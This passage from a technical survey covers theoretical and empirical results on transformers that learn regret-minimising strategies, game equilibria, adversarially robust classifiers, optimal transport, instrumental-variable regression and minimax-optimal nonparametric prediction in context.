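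The theorem covers the first penalty, and its strategies are vectors of limited length rather than probabilities. It also requires training losses distributed symmetrically around zero. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, note a further gap between training and use, because the step that moves the output back into the allowed region happens only after training. They therefore put a softmax at the end of the layer and include it in the loss. With independent Gaussian losses, they prove that the regret loss has a stationary point, where its gradient is zero, at which the strategy is exactly

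softmax(−k × sum of past losses)

with k of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This is multiplicative weights, which they call smoothed fictitious play. The result is weaker than the earlier theorem in one respect, because they don't show that the stationary point is a global minimum or that training reaches it.

A separate experiment tested training with three moves, 20 rounds and three runs from random initial weights. The learned strategies were close to those of multiplicative weights with k = 0.446, which is about 2/√20. On average, moving only 2.71 per cent of the probability would make them match. This is good evidence that training can find the rule in a small problem where the architecture already provides the final softmax.

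Park and Ozdaglar also trained ordinary softmax transformers with two and four layers. On sequences in which one move was better on average, the regret after 20 rounds was 4.38 with two layers and 4.32 with four, compared with 7.02 for playing all moves equally often. The networks therefore learned from the history, but equal play is a weak baseline, and the researchers didn't compare these deeper networks with multiplicative weights.

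One experiment used a version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium probabilities are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and measured how much a player could gain by switching to a single fixed move. More layers did not consistently reduce this gain. After 20 rounds, it was 0.083 for one layer, 0.047 for two and 0.065 for four, compared with 0.111 for playing the three moves equally often.

Low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium in any finite game. A stronger condition, low swap regret, also rules out gains from rules such as "play paper whenever you would have played rock". Park and Ozdaglar build a layer for this with one head per move. The heads produce the columns of a matrix Q, and the strategy is the probability vector π that satisfies π = Qπ. This is another linear system, which the network solves by multiplying by Q repeatedly. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the largest gain from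 replacing one move with another was 0.063, compared with 0.062 for the classical algorithm. To get this result, they multiplied the learned step size by the number of moves, which corrected for a difference in scale between training and play. Without the correction, the gain was 0.097.

### Regret in language models

Park and colleagues also measured the regret of language models that had no special training for this task, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. In each round, the researchers gave the model the past losses of every move and asked it for a probability for each move, without mentioning regret or suggesting an algorithm.

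In most tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. The researchers estimated its growth rate by fitting a power of t to the regret after t rounds. An exponent below 1 indicates that the average regret per round is falling. The table shows the exponents over 500 rounds. Follow-the-perturbed-leader, the last method in the table, adds random noise to each move's total loss and picks the move with the lowest result.

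| Losses | GPT-4o | Follow-the-regularised-leader | Follow-the-perturbed-leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o's exponent was higher than both algorithms' exponents in every row, and its fit for the linear trend was not statistically significant. In these runs, GPT-4o saw only the total loss of each move, which kept the prompts short. With the full history, the models sometimes had lower regret than the algorithms.

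The failures are more informative about what the models were doing. When the better of two moves alternated, GPT-4 recognised the pattern and did well. But when Park and colleagues added noise to an alternating sequence, they could no longer rule out regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Nor could they rule it out against an adversary that gave a loss of 10 to whichever move GPT-4 was more likely to play, and 0 to the other. A player who chooses a move with certainty in each round loses 10 every time, while the better fixed move loses at most 5 per round on average.

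A general no-regret algorithm guarantees low regret on every sequence of losses, so these cases are evidence against GPT-4 running one throughout. Park and colleagues fitted a model in which the player responds to the total losses with random noise. This model predicted GPT-4's regret well when it was low, but not in the failed cases. Small transformers trained on the regret loss handled both difficult sequences about as well as follow-the-regularised-leader. In repeated games with random payoffs, however, GPT-4 had lower regret than these transformers.

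### A network trained to output equilibria

A network can also receive the complete payoff table and output an equilibrium in one forward pass. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *NfgTransformer*, trained a transformer to do this by minimising the most that any player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The training data contained no solved games or steps of an algorithm.

The network has one vector for every move of every player, all starting at zero. Each block first combines a move's vector with the payoffs and the other players' moves in every possible outcome. It then uses attention to collect, for each move, information from all the outcomes in which that move occurs. Finally, it passes information between the moves. Relabelling the moves changes only the labels in the answer, and the number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the game.

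Liu and colleagues tested the network on random games that were not restricted to zero-sum payoffs. Exact equilibria are much harder to compute without that restriction. The table shows the largest gain from deviating, with payoffs scaled to a variance of about 1.

| Blocks | 2 players, 16 moves | 2 players, 64 moves | 3 players, 8 moves | 3 players, 16 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.077 |
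| 4 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.030 |

Depth mattered much more than the size of the vectors. With eight blocks, two players and 16 moves, reducing the vectors from 128 entries to 32 raised the gain only from 0.031 to 0.034. Depth should matter more if the blocks refine an answer step by step, although a deeper network also has more weights. A plain network of fully connected layers, with at least roughly as many weights as the largest transformer, left a gain of 0.39 on the same games.

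To see what happens between the blocks, Liu and colleagues trained a simpler version, with a single attention head, on 22 families of games from economics and game theory with ten moves per player. They then examined its attention weights on a new game in which two firms compete on price. In the first block, each move attended equally to all its outcomes because every vector was zero. In the second block, each move attended to the outcome in which the opponent responds best to it. In the last few blocks, every move attended to the opponent's equilibrium move, and this pattern didn't change from block to block.

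This sequence resembles a search that starts from best responses and settles on an equilibrium. But attention weights show only where a block gets its information, not what it computes, and Liu and colleagues did not match the blocks to the steps of a known algorithm. Repeated best responses alone would cycle endlessly in matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in fixed moves, yet the network also solved a game whose equilibrium requires random play. In a game from the family that was hardest for the network, it found no equilibrium and its attention weights did not settle.

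## Which min-max problems reduce to a linear solve or a single minimisation?

The game solvers in the previous section update both sides step by step. This is unnecessary when a formula gives one side's best response to every choice of the other. Substituting that formula into the objective removes that side and leaves an ordinary minimisation.

The quadratic problem from the previous section is an example:

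f(x, y) = ½xᵀPx + xᵀBy − ½yᵀRy − cᵀx − dᵀy

If R is invertible, the best response of the maximising side is y = R⁻¹(Bᵀx − d). Substituting this leaves a minimisation over x, whose solution satisfies

(P + BR⁻¹Bᵀ)x = c + BR⁻¹d

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the regression solvers apply without a look-ahead step. The method fails for f = xy, where R is zero. For any nonzero x, xy can be made arbitrarily large by choosing y, so there is no best response. Bounding y can restore one. If y must lie between −1 and 1, the maximum of xy is |x|, and the problem reduces to minimising |x|.

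### The best classifier under attack

A formula of this last kind makes robust classification solvable in context. In Kumano's tasks, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yUa, where a is a Gaussian vector with mean μ and covariance Σ. The rotation U changes from task to task, and the network must infer it from the examples in the prompt. An adversary may shift the query by a distance of at most ρ but does not change the examples.

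Take U = I to keep the formulas short. A linear classifier with weights h predicts the sign of ⟨h, x⟩, so it is right when y⟨h, x⟩ is positive. The most harmful shift points directly against h and lowers this number by ρ‖h‖. The error rate under attack is therefore

Φ(−(⟨μ, h⟩ − ρ‖h‖) / √(hᵀΣh))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The adversary no longer appears in the problem, except through the term ρ‖h‖. If ρ is smaller than ‖μ‖, the error is lowest at

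h = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖h‖ = ρ

or at any positive multiple of this h. Without an adversary τ is zero, and the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ.

For example, let Σ be diagonal with entries 1 and 4, let μ = (2, 2), and let ρ be about 1.08. Then τ = 1, because the weights (2/2, 2/5) = (1, 0.4) have length about 1.08.

| Classifier | Weights | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
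| Standard, τ = 0 | (2, 0.5) | 1.27% | 10.7% |
| Robust, τ = 1 | (1, 0.4) | 1.44% | 10.0% |

The standard classifier gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second, because the first is less noisy. This makes ‖h‖ larger relative to the signal ⟨μ, h⟩, which helps the adversary. The robust classifier reduces the ratio of the weights to 2.5.

No classifier, even a nonlinear one, has a lower error under attack. Kumano proves this using the worst shift against the linear classifier. In the example, the weights are (1, 0.4), and this shift moves the class means from ±(2, 2) to ±(1, 1.6). The best classifier for the shifted data has weights Σ⁻¹(1, 1.6), which is (1, 0.4) again. The classifier and the shift are therefore best responses to each other, so the pair is a saddle point.

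### Computing the robust weights in a few layers

With many examples, a linear attention layer can obtain two quantities from the prompt: the mean μ and the matrix S = Σ + μμᵀ. Using S in place of Σ in the formula changes the length of h but not its direction, so the predicted classes stay the same. In Kumano's simplest construction each layer multiplies by S once, so L layers can reach combinations of μ, Sμ and so on up to Sᴸ⁻¹μ, which form a Krylov subspace. In the example Sμ = (18, 24), and

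1.4μ − 0.1Sμ = (1, 0.4)

Two layers produce this combination if their step sizes are about 1.47 and −0.07.

Kumano proves that r layers are always enough, where r is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ for which μ has a component in the eigenspace. In the example, r is 2. With N examples in the prompt, the error exceeds the lowest possible error by about 1/N, up to a constant factor. This excess shrinks faster than the roughly 1/√N errors in the estimates of μ and S because the error rate is flat around its minimum, so a small mistake in the weights raises it only in proportion to the square of the mistake. Fewer layers can also come close to the lowest error, as in an experiment with r = 10 where a trained two-layer network was nearly optimal.

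Because μ and Σ are the same in every task, training can fit the step sizes to the eigenvalues and the attack radius. The network never computes τ from its prompt, so it still uses the old τ if the attack radius later increases. Kumano leaves tasks with different means or covariances to future work.

### The maximisation happens in training

The adversary affects the network only through the training loss and has no part in the forward pass. The output of the linear transformer is linear in the query, so for each prompt it has some effective weight vector w. The loss on that prompt is

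ℓ(y⟨w, x⟩ − ρ‖w‖)

where ℓ is a decreasing convex function such as the logistic loss. Even training needs no search for the worst shift, because the term ρ‖w‖ already accounts for it.

Standard training omits ρ‖w‖. With unlimited tasks and examples, its minimum gives the direction Σ⁻¹μ, however deep the network is. If r is at least 2, this differs from the robust direction, so the error under attack stays above the optimum by a fixed amount. The network can represent the robust weights, but they don't minimise the standard loss. If r is 1, the two directions coincide and standard training is optimal. For adversarial training on T tasks, Kumano proves that the weights with the lowest training loss have an excess error of order 1/√T + 1/N.

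That theorem assumes that training finds the minimum. Kumano's result on gradient flow drops this assumption, but only for two layers and r ≤ 2. It also fixes three of the four weight matrices at the identity and trains only the key–query matrix of the second layer. The effective weights w are then a linear function of the trained matrix plus a constant, which makes the loss convex. After training time s, the excess error is of order 1/s + 1/√T + 1/N, provided the weights stay bounded. If all the matrices are trainable, the loss is no longer convex, and the proof doesn't apply.

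Gaining robustness lowers clean accuracy, as the example shows, and Kumano proves that for r ≥ 2 this loss remains with unlimited data. The next table gives accuracies in per cent. The models for the synthetic tasks had ten layers of linear attention and were given 1,000 examples per prompt. Those for the image tasks were six-layer softmax transformers, tested on classes absent from training.

| Task | Standard training, clean | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
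|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 98.4 | 45.1 | 94.0 | 77.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4 | 27.6 | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0 | 23.8 | 74.6 | 62.4 |

A softmax transformer with MLP blocks is not linear in the query, so the worst shift has no formula. Kumano therefore searched for it in the image tasks with ten gradient steps per query during training. The attacks changed 512 summary features of each image, which is less realistic than changing its pixels.

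On the synthetic tasks, longer prompts made the standard networks less robust. Their accuracy under attack fell from 63.5 per cent with 10 examples to 45.1 per cent with 1,000. A likely reason is that more examples let a network estimate the vulnerable direction, Σ⁻¹μ, more precisely.

In an earlier paper, *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) proved that a single adversarially trained layer can favour robust features in tasks it has not seen. Robust features are strongly tied to the label, and non-robust features are weakly tied to it. The adversary may change every feature by a small amount. Suppose the label is ±1, one feature equals the label, and 19 others each average 0.05 times the label. A classifier with equal weights has an average margin of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Changing all 20 features by about 0.1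 cancels this margin, although it hardly affects the strong feature.

Their guarantee concerns the average margin, which doesn't determine how often the classifier is wrong. It also allows only two sizes of informative feature. The 2026 paper bounds the error rate and allows any mean, covariance and rotation, but it assumes Gaussian data, while the one-layer result also covers other distributions.

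### Optimal transport as a smooth minimisation

In optimal transport, the formula removes the minimising side instead. The problem is to move mass from n points x_i to n points y_j at the lowest total cost, where each point holds a mass of 1/n. The cost of moving one unit from x_i to y_j is C_ij = ‖x_i − y_j‖². A transport plan P lists how much mass goes from each x_i to each y_j, so its rows and columns must each sum to 1/n. Sorting a list is a special case in which the x_i are the numbers and the y_j are the positions in order.

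The entropy-regularised version adds λ Σ P_ij log P_ij to the cost, which spreads the mass out slightly. To turn the constraints into an opponent, introduce a price u_i for each row and v_j for each column:

min over P, max over u and v, of Σ_ij P_ij C_ij + λ Σ_ij P_ij log P_ij − Σ_i u_i(Σ_j P_ij − 1/n) − Σ_j v_j(Σ_i P_ij − 1/n)

If a row or column has the wrong sum, its price can raise the objective without limit, so the best plan must satisfy the constraints. The objective is convex in P and linear in the prices, and here it makes no difference which side moves first. For given prices, setting the derivative with respect to P_ij to zero gives the best plan:

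P_ij = exp((u_i + v_j − C_ij)/λ − 1)

Substituting this and reversing the sign leaves a single minimisation over the prices, called the dual problem:

λ Σ_ij exp((u_i + v_j − C_ij)/λ − 1) − (1/n) Σ_i u_i − (1/n) Σ_j v_j

This function is smooth and convex, and it has 2n unknowns instead of n². Its derivative with respect to u_i is the sum of row i minus 1/n, so gradient descent increases u_i when row i holds too little mass. The entropy term is essential because without it the objective is linear in P, and setting the derivative to zero no longer determines a plan.

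Daneshmand (2024), in *Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers*, shows that softmax attention suits this problem, because the plan is itself an exponential. Token i holds x_i, y_i, their squared norms, the current prices u_i and v_i, and some constants. The squared norms allow an inner product of two tokens to equal (u_i + v_j − C_ij)/λ − 1, and softmax exponentiates it to get P_ij. Like Yan and colleagues' dummy token, an extra token adds 1 to the sum by which softmax divides. With suitable values, the first head then adds

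γ (1/n − Σ_j P_ij) / (1 + Σ_j P_ij)

to u_i. This is a gradient step whose size, γ/(1 + Σ_j P_ij), adapts to the row. The second head does the same for the columns and v. One attention layer with two heads therefore takes one step, and the MLP blocks do nothing.

Suppose the x points are 0 and 1, the y points are 1 and 0, and λ = 0.5. With all prices at zero, each row sums to 0.418 instead of 0.5, so the first layer raises each price by 0.058γ. In the final plan, 88 per cent of the mass at each x point goes to the y point with the same value, and 12 per cent goes to the other. With λ = 0.1, less than 0.01 per cent goes to the other point.

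### The depth bound and the prompt layout for transport

Daneshmand proves that in a network of ℓ layers, the attention pattern of at least one layer approximates the regularised plan with an error proportional to n^(3/2)/√ℓ. Halving the error thus takes four times as many layers. The constant is very large. The theorem requires

ℓ ≥ 64n³ r exp(3r/λ)

where r here measures how far the starting point is from the solution. For n = 4 and λ = 0.005, the value in Daneshmand's experiments, even r = 0.05 would require about 2 × 10¹⁵ layers. In practice the construction does much better. With 2,000 layers, it turned the list 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0 into 0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73, and the same weights also approximately sorted eight numbers.

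Daneshmand's bound doesn't show that one fixed set of weights is accurate for lists of every length, although the paper presents it as such a guarantee. The construction works for any n, but the proof of the bound uses a step size γ that depends on n and r, and γ is part of the weights.

Sinkhorn's method, the usual solver for this problem, alternately rescales the rows and columns to have the right sums. It reaches an error of ε in only about log(1/ε) steps. Each rescaling adds a multiple of the logarithm of a row or column sum to the corresponding price. An MLP block could approximate this logarithm, so a much shallower construction seems possible.

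The prompt has to provide the squared norms, the constants, the extra token and the space for the prices. Daneshmand calls this prompt engineering and tested it by training 20-layer networks to sort seven numbers. With the full layout, the attention patterns moved towards the correct matching from layer to layer, and the network also gave good approximations for lists of eight and nine. With only x_i, y_i and a blank entry in each token, the result was much worse. However, the second network had much smaller weight matrices, because its tokens had 3 entries instead of 11, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the added information from that of the extra width.

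### Instrumental variables and nested minimisation

Some problems contain two optimisations without containing an opponent. Two-stage least squares, a standard method in econometrics, is one of them. It deals with regression in which a hidden factor affects both the input x and the output y. For example, ability may raise both a person's years of schooling and their wages, so ordinary least squares overstates the effect of schooling. An instrument z is a variable that affects x but is unrelated to the hidden factor and affects y only through x. The model is

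y = ⟨β, x⟩ + ε₁, x = Θᵀz + ε₂

where the errors ε₁ and ε₂ are correlated. The first stage predicts x from z, and the second regresses y on the predicted x. With the data in matrices Z and X and a vector Y, this means

minimise ‖Y − ZΘ̂β‖² over β, where Θ̂ minimises ‖X − ZΘ‖² over Θ

Such a nested problem is called bilevel rather than min-max, because the inner problem minimises its own objective instead of maximising the outer one. Each stage is an ordinary linear solve.

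Four examples have z = (−1, −1, 1, 1) and a hidden factor of (−1, 1, −1, 1). x is the sum of z and the hidden factor, (−2, 0, 0, 2), and y is x plus the hidden factor, (−3, 1, −1, 3), so the true β is 1. Ordinary least squares of y on x gives 12/8 = 1.5. The first stage regresses x on z and gives Θ̂ = 4/4 = 1, so the predicted x equals z. Regressing y on the predicted x then gives 4/4 = 1, the true β.

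Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, construct a transformer that improves both estimates at every step, instead of finishing the first stage before it starts the second:

Θ ← Θ − ηZᵀ(ZΘ − X)

β ← β − αΘᵀZᵀ(ZΘβ − Y)

Both lines use Θ and β from the previous step. In the example, with both step sizes at 1/8 and both estimates starting at zero, β is 0.25 after two steps, 0.78 after four and 0.97 after six. Liang and colleagues prove that β converges exponentially to the two-stage solution when the step sizes are small enough, and the slower stage determines the rate.

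Each step takes two layers of ReLU attention. For p inputs and q instruments, the first layer uses 2p heads to compute the predicted x of every example from the current Θ. The second layer uses 2(p + 1) heads to update Θ and β. The weights are the same at every step, so a looped transformer can run the method. Every token stores a copy of Θ and β and has qp + 3p + q + 3 entries in total, or 78 for five inputs and ten instruments.

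Liang and colleagues trained a network of about this size, with a two-layer block looped ten times, on prompts of up to 50 examples. The hidden factor affected the examples but not the query. If it had affected the query in the same way, ordinary least squares would have given better predictions, even with the wrong β. On standard tasks the network was about as accurate as two-stage least squares, and both did better than ordinary least squares. The researchers estimated β from the network by changing one entry of the query at a time and measuring how the output changed.

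The trained network was more accurate than two-stage least squares when the instruments were weak (had little effect on x), when their effect was quadratic, and when there were fewer instruments than inputs. It therefore doesn't compute the exact two-stage solution, which is unsurprising because it was trained to predict accurately, not to match a particular estimator. It could still be running something like the construction, because ten steps may be too few to converge, and stopping early tends to make estimates smaller and more stable.

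Instrumental-variable regression also has a min-max form, and Liang and colleagues cite earlier work that uses one for nonlinear models. In the linear case, let an opponent choose a combination Zw of the instruments that lines up with the remaining errors:

min over β, max over w, of ⟨Zw, Y − Xβ⟩ − ½‖Zw‖²

The opponent's best response is to regress the errors on the instruments, which gives w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ(Y − Xβ). Substituting this w into the objective leaves half the squared length of the regression's fitted values. Minimising that over β gives the two-stage solution. The bilevel and min-max problems therefore give the same estimate of β, and a transformer can compute it without simulating the opponent.

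### Covariate balancing and support vectors

Covariate balancing can estimate causal effects when there is no instrument but all the factors that matter are observed. Suppose treated and untreated patients differ in age and health. The method gives each patient i a weight α_i between 0 and 1, with the weights in each group summing to one, so that the weighted groups are similar in age and health. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' weighted average outcomes.

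Zhang, Jennings and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundation Model*, choose the weights by a worst-case criterion. Let W_i be 1 for treated patients and −1 for the others, and let f(X_i) be the outcome to expect without treatment for a patient with characteristics X_i. Differences between the groups then bias the estimate by Σ_i α_i W_i f(X_i). Since f is unknown, the problem is

min over α, max over f, of (Σ_i α_i W_i f(X_i))²

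Let f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is a vector of features and θ has length at most one. The worst θ points along Σ_i α_i W_i φ(X_i), just as the worst shift of a query points against the classifier's weights. The maximum is therefore the squared length of this sum. This equals αᵀKα, a quadratic function of α, where K_ij = W_i W_j ⟨φ(X_i), φ(X_j)⟩.

For example, let φ(x) = x, with one treated patient at x = 1 and two untreated patients at x = 0 and x = 4. Equal weights on the untreated patients give an average x of 2, so the worst-case squared bias is 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give an average of 1 and remove the bias. But because the weights must stay between 0 and 1, the general problem is a constrained minimisation, not just a linear solve.

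This minimisation is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a classifier that here predicts from the characteristics who received treatment. With a suitable penalty λ, the trained classifier's score for patient i, apart from a constant, is

Σ_j (α_j W_j / λ) ⟨φ(X_j), φ(X_i)⟩

and the α_j in this formula are the best balancing weights. Zhang and colleagues match this sum to an attention layer whose queries and keys are equal. The exponential of k_i and k_j's scaled inner product plays the role of ⟨φ(X_j), φ(X_i)⟩, and the values v_j supply the coefficients. The match requires dividing each term by the sum of the exponentials for patient j, who supplies the value. Standard softmax attention divides by the sum for patient i, who receives the output, so the two agree exactly only when these sums are equal.

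In the basic version, the values v_j are trainable parameters. Gradient descent on the support vector loss finds the balancing weights for one dataset, and the forward pass only evaluates the classifier. To handle new datasets without further training, Zhang and colleagues add a network that computes the values from the keys and the treatments. They train it on many datasets with the same loss, without using any solved balancing problems. The trained network outputs approximate balancing weights in one forward pass.

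On 5,000 synthetic datasets, each with its own random causal structure, this version matched the best of the methods fitted separately to each test dataset and was about 100 times faster. The layers before the last one must do most of the computation that finds the weights, but neither the theorem nor these experiments identify an algorithm in them. The duality describes only the form of the answer in the last layer.

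## What does it mean to call a transformer a minimax-optimal learner?

For a minimax-optimal learner, in the statistical sense from the first section, the worst case appears only in the performance guarantee. There is no opponent whose choices enter the forward pass or the training loss, as there is in the games and robust classifiers above.

Suppose the outputs are y_i = f(x_i) plus noise, where f belongs to a class F. The minimax error with n examples is

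min over methods f̂, max over f in F, of E(f̂(x_q) − f(x_q))²

E averages over the random examples and the query. The minimum is over every way of turning a prompt into a prediction, however slow. A method reaches the minimax rate if its error on every function in F stays within a constant factor of this minimum as n grows. The constant can be large, so two methods with the same rate may differ greatly in accuracy.

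### Where the rate comes from

The class usually contains all functions of d variables with smoothness α. Roughly, α = 1 means the function's values change at a bounded rate, and α = 2 means its slopes do. For α = 2 and d = 4, the rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)) is n^(−1/2), so halving the mean squared error takes four times as many examples.

To see why, consider a method that uses only the examples within a distance h of the query. A suitable polynomial matches the function there to within about h^α, which contributes about h^(2α) to the squared error. About nh^d examples lie in this region, so the noise contributes about 1/(nh^d). The two contributions are equal when h = n^(−1/(2α+d)), and both then match the minimax rate up to constant factors. With 10,000 examples, α = 2 and d = 4, h is about 0.32, the region contains about 100 examples, and the squared error is about 0.01, up to constant factors.

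No method can do better, because the function might have small bumps of width h and height h^α, and too few examples fall on each bump to distinguish it from noise.

### A small linear system around the query

Ching and colleagues construct a transformer that carries out this local fit. Let u_i = (x_i − x_q)/h, and let φ(u_i) list the products of entries of u_i up to degree ⌈α⌉, starting with the constant 1. The network has to minimise

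Σ_i K(u_i) (y_i − ⟨w, φ(u_i)⟩)²

where K(u) is (1 − ‖u‖₁)² if the absolute entries of u sum to less than 1, and zero otherwise. At the query u = 0, so every feature except the constant is zero and the prediction is the first entry of w. For α = 2 and d = 4 there are 15 features, so w solves a linear system with 15 unknowns, however long the prompt.

For example, suppose f(x) = 10x, h = 1, the query is at 0, and the examples are at 0.2 and 0.5, with weights 0.64 and 0.25. A weighted average of the outputs 2 and 5 gives 2.84, but a line through the two points gives the correct answer, 0. An earlier construction by Shen and colleagues uses weighted averages and reaches the best rate only for α up to 1.

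The network works in three stages:

- Three blocks centre the data. Attention sends x_q to every example, and the MLPs compute u_i and the square root of K(u_i). This root consists of straight pieces, so ReLU functions reproduce it exactly.
- MLP blocks multiply the entries of u_i to form the polynomial features, then multiply the features and outputs by the root. The error falls exponentially with depth, so a number of blocks proportional to log n is enough.
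- Attention layers run gradient descent on the resulting least-squares problem, again for about log n steps.

This small number of steps is enough because, with high probability, the condition number stays bounded as n grows. This requires the inputs to cover the whole region fairly evenly. The final mean squared error differs from that of the exact local fit by at most C/n, for some constant C.

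For α = 2 and d = 4, each token has 43 entries and each MLP block has 1,536 hidden units, regardless of n. Only the number of blocks grows with n, so the number of weights is of order log n. The constants are large, however, and in the proof the polynomial features alone take at least 42 blocks. The width h and the polynomial degree are fixed in the weights, so the construction suits one prompt length and one smoothness.

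### From the construction to a trained network

The guarantee for a trained network applies to the weights with the lowest loss on a set of pretraining sequences, each with n examples and a query. Ching and colleagues prove that the error of these weights is at most about twice that of the construction, plus a term that shrinks as the number of sequences grows. Having few weights helps because a small family of networks has fewer ways to fit the training data by accident. The number of sequences needed is of order n^(2α/(2α+d)) log³ n, which is √n log³ n in the example. At n = 10,000, the logarithmic factor is about 1,000, ten times as large as √n.

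The proof uses the construction only to show that some network in the family is accurate. The network with the lowest training loss could reach the same rate by a different algorithm. The result also holds for weights whose training loss exceeds the minimum by an amount on the order of the minimax rate, but Ching and colleagues don't show that training gets that close.

In an experiment, they trained a 12-block network on 32 million sequences, with three-dimensional inputs and α = 3. As n increased, the network's error fell in much the same way as that of a local cubic fit, and was lower throughout. This is only a weak test of the rate, because n ranged from 15 to 35, and the theory predicts a fall of only about 43 per cent over that range.

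### Learning the features in pretraining

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki divide the work differently in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*. A deep network turns each input x into N features φ(x), and a single linear attention layer then predicts

(1/n) Σ_i y_i φ(x_i)ᵀ G φ(x_q)

where G is a matrix of weights. Every task combines the same basis functions with different coefficients. Pretraining can therefore learn the basis, and the prompt only has to supply the coefficients. One layer is enough because the features have the same covariance in every prompt, so G can act as a preconditioner.

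With T pretraining tasks, the error is at most a constant times

N^(−2α/d) + (N log N)/n + (N² log N)/T

The first term is the part of the function that N features cannot express. The second is the error in estimating N coefficients from n examples, and the third is the error from learning G. For α = 2 and d = 4, N = √n balances the first two terms. At n = 10,000, this means 100 features and about a million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. With far fewer tasks, the third term dominates and longer prompts stop helping.

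The next table compares the two designs for α = 2 and d = 4, leaving out constants. Ching and colleagues say the second design has about √n weights, but G alone has N² = n entries.

| | Ching and colleagues | Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Polynomials centred on the query | Basis learned in pretraining |
| Solver | About log n gradient steps | One attention layer |
| Number of weights | log n | n |
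| Pretraining sequences | √n log³ n | n^(3/2) log n |

Learning the basis can help when the basis functions are rough. Suppose they have smoothness 1, but N of them still approximate each task as well as in the case α = 2. For d = 4, a method that knows only that the functions have smoothness 1 can guarantee an error rate no better than n^(−1/3). A network that has learned the basis reaches n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm. It can beat the minimax rate for smoothness 1 because the tasks come from a much smaller class of functions. But the theorem requires about n⁴ pretraining tasks, or 100 million for prompts of 100 examples.

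A fixed basis works less well for functions whose roughness is concentrated in a few places. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki consider this a limit on all in-context learning, since the weights cannot change after training. That seems too strong, because a transformer with several attention layers can compute features that depend on the prompt. Ching and colleagues' network does this when it centres its polynomials on the query.

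### Data near curved surfaces

With many input variables, the minimax rate is extremely slow. Real data often vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates, so that they lie close to curved surfaces of low dimension. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, study data from several such surfaces. Surface k has dimension d_k, contains a share π_k of the data, and carries a function of smoothness α_k. They prove that the best possible rate is

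Σ_k π_k (nπ_k)^(−2α_k/(2α_k+d_k))

Suppose 90 per cent of 10,000 examples lie on a curve and 10 per cent on a four-dimensional surface, with α = 2 on both. The sum is about 0.004, and most of it comes from the smaller group. If each example has 100 coordinates and a method ignores the curve and the surface, the ordinary rate gives about 0.7.

Seo and Kim's softmax transformer first uses only the inputs to estimate the directions in which the surface runs near the query. It then fits a polynomial in those directions. The depth grows like log n, but the width can grow as a high power of n because the network compares a fixed list of candidate shapes for the surface. For a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space with α = 2, their bound on the length of this list is of order n²³. The weights also contain the dimension and smoothness of each surface. The construction therefore shows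 that a transformer can attain the rate in principle, but leaves open whether a network of practical size does.

The guarantee for trained networks includes a separate term for imperfect optimisation, equal to the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest possible loss. The network achieves the minimax rate if this gap is no larger than that rate and there are enough pretraining tasks.

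### Unknown smoothness and shifted tasks

The minimax error concerns the hardest function in a class, but training minimises an average over tasks. Seo and Kim give an extreme example: if every task is the zero function, a network that always predicts zero makes no error. A lower bound on the error for the hardest function therefore doesn't show how low the average error could be.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a lower bound on average error. They pretrain on random functions of several smoothness levels, then test on functions of one level, β. Even a method that knows the test distribution cannot beat the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) on average. A large enough pretrained transformer reaches this rate for every β in the mixture, even though β is not given in the prompt.

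The Bayesian explanation starts from the posterior mean, which is the prediction with the lowest average squared error. It averages over the possible functions, weighting each by how common it was in pretraining and how well it fits the prompt. With more examples, this average gets closer to the true function, and it does so faster if the function is smoother. Ma and colleagues show that a transformer with three blocks and one attention head can approximate the posterior mean as closely as desired, but they don't bound the transformer's width. Their theorem doesn't identify any solver inside the network.

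The same argument covers test tasks with different frequencies from those in pretraining. Let E be the amount by which the network's average error in pretraining exceeds that of the posterior mean. The error on the test tasks is then at most

4R √((χ² + 1)E) + 2 × (error of the posterior mean on the test tasks)

where R bounds the size of the functions and χ² measures how far the test distribution is from the pretraining distribution. If the test uses only one kind of task, which made up 1 per cent of pretraining, then χ² + 1 = 100. Keeping the first term unchanged requires an E that is 100 times smaller, and so a larger network or more pretraining data. If that kind of task never occurred in pretraining, χ² is infinite and the bound is empty.

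In an experiment with a 24-layer transformer and 30 examples per prompt, the error fell as the functions became smoother. A moderate shift in the test distribution changed the error only slightly.

### Does a larger network tolerate a larger shift?

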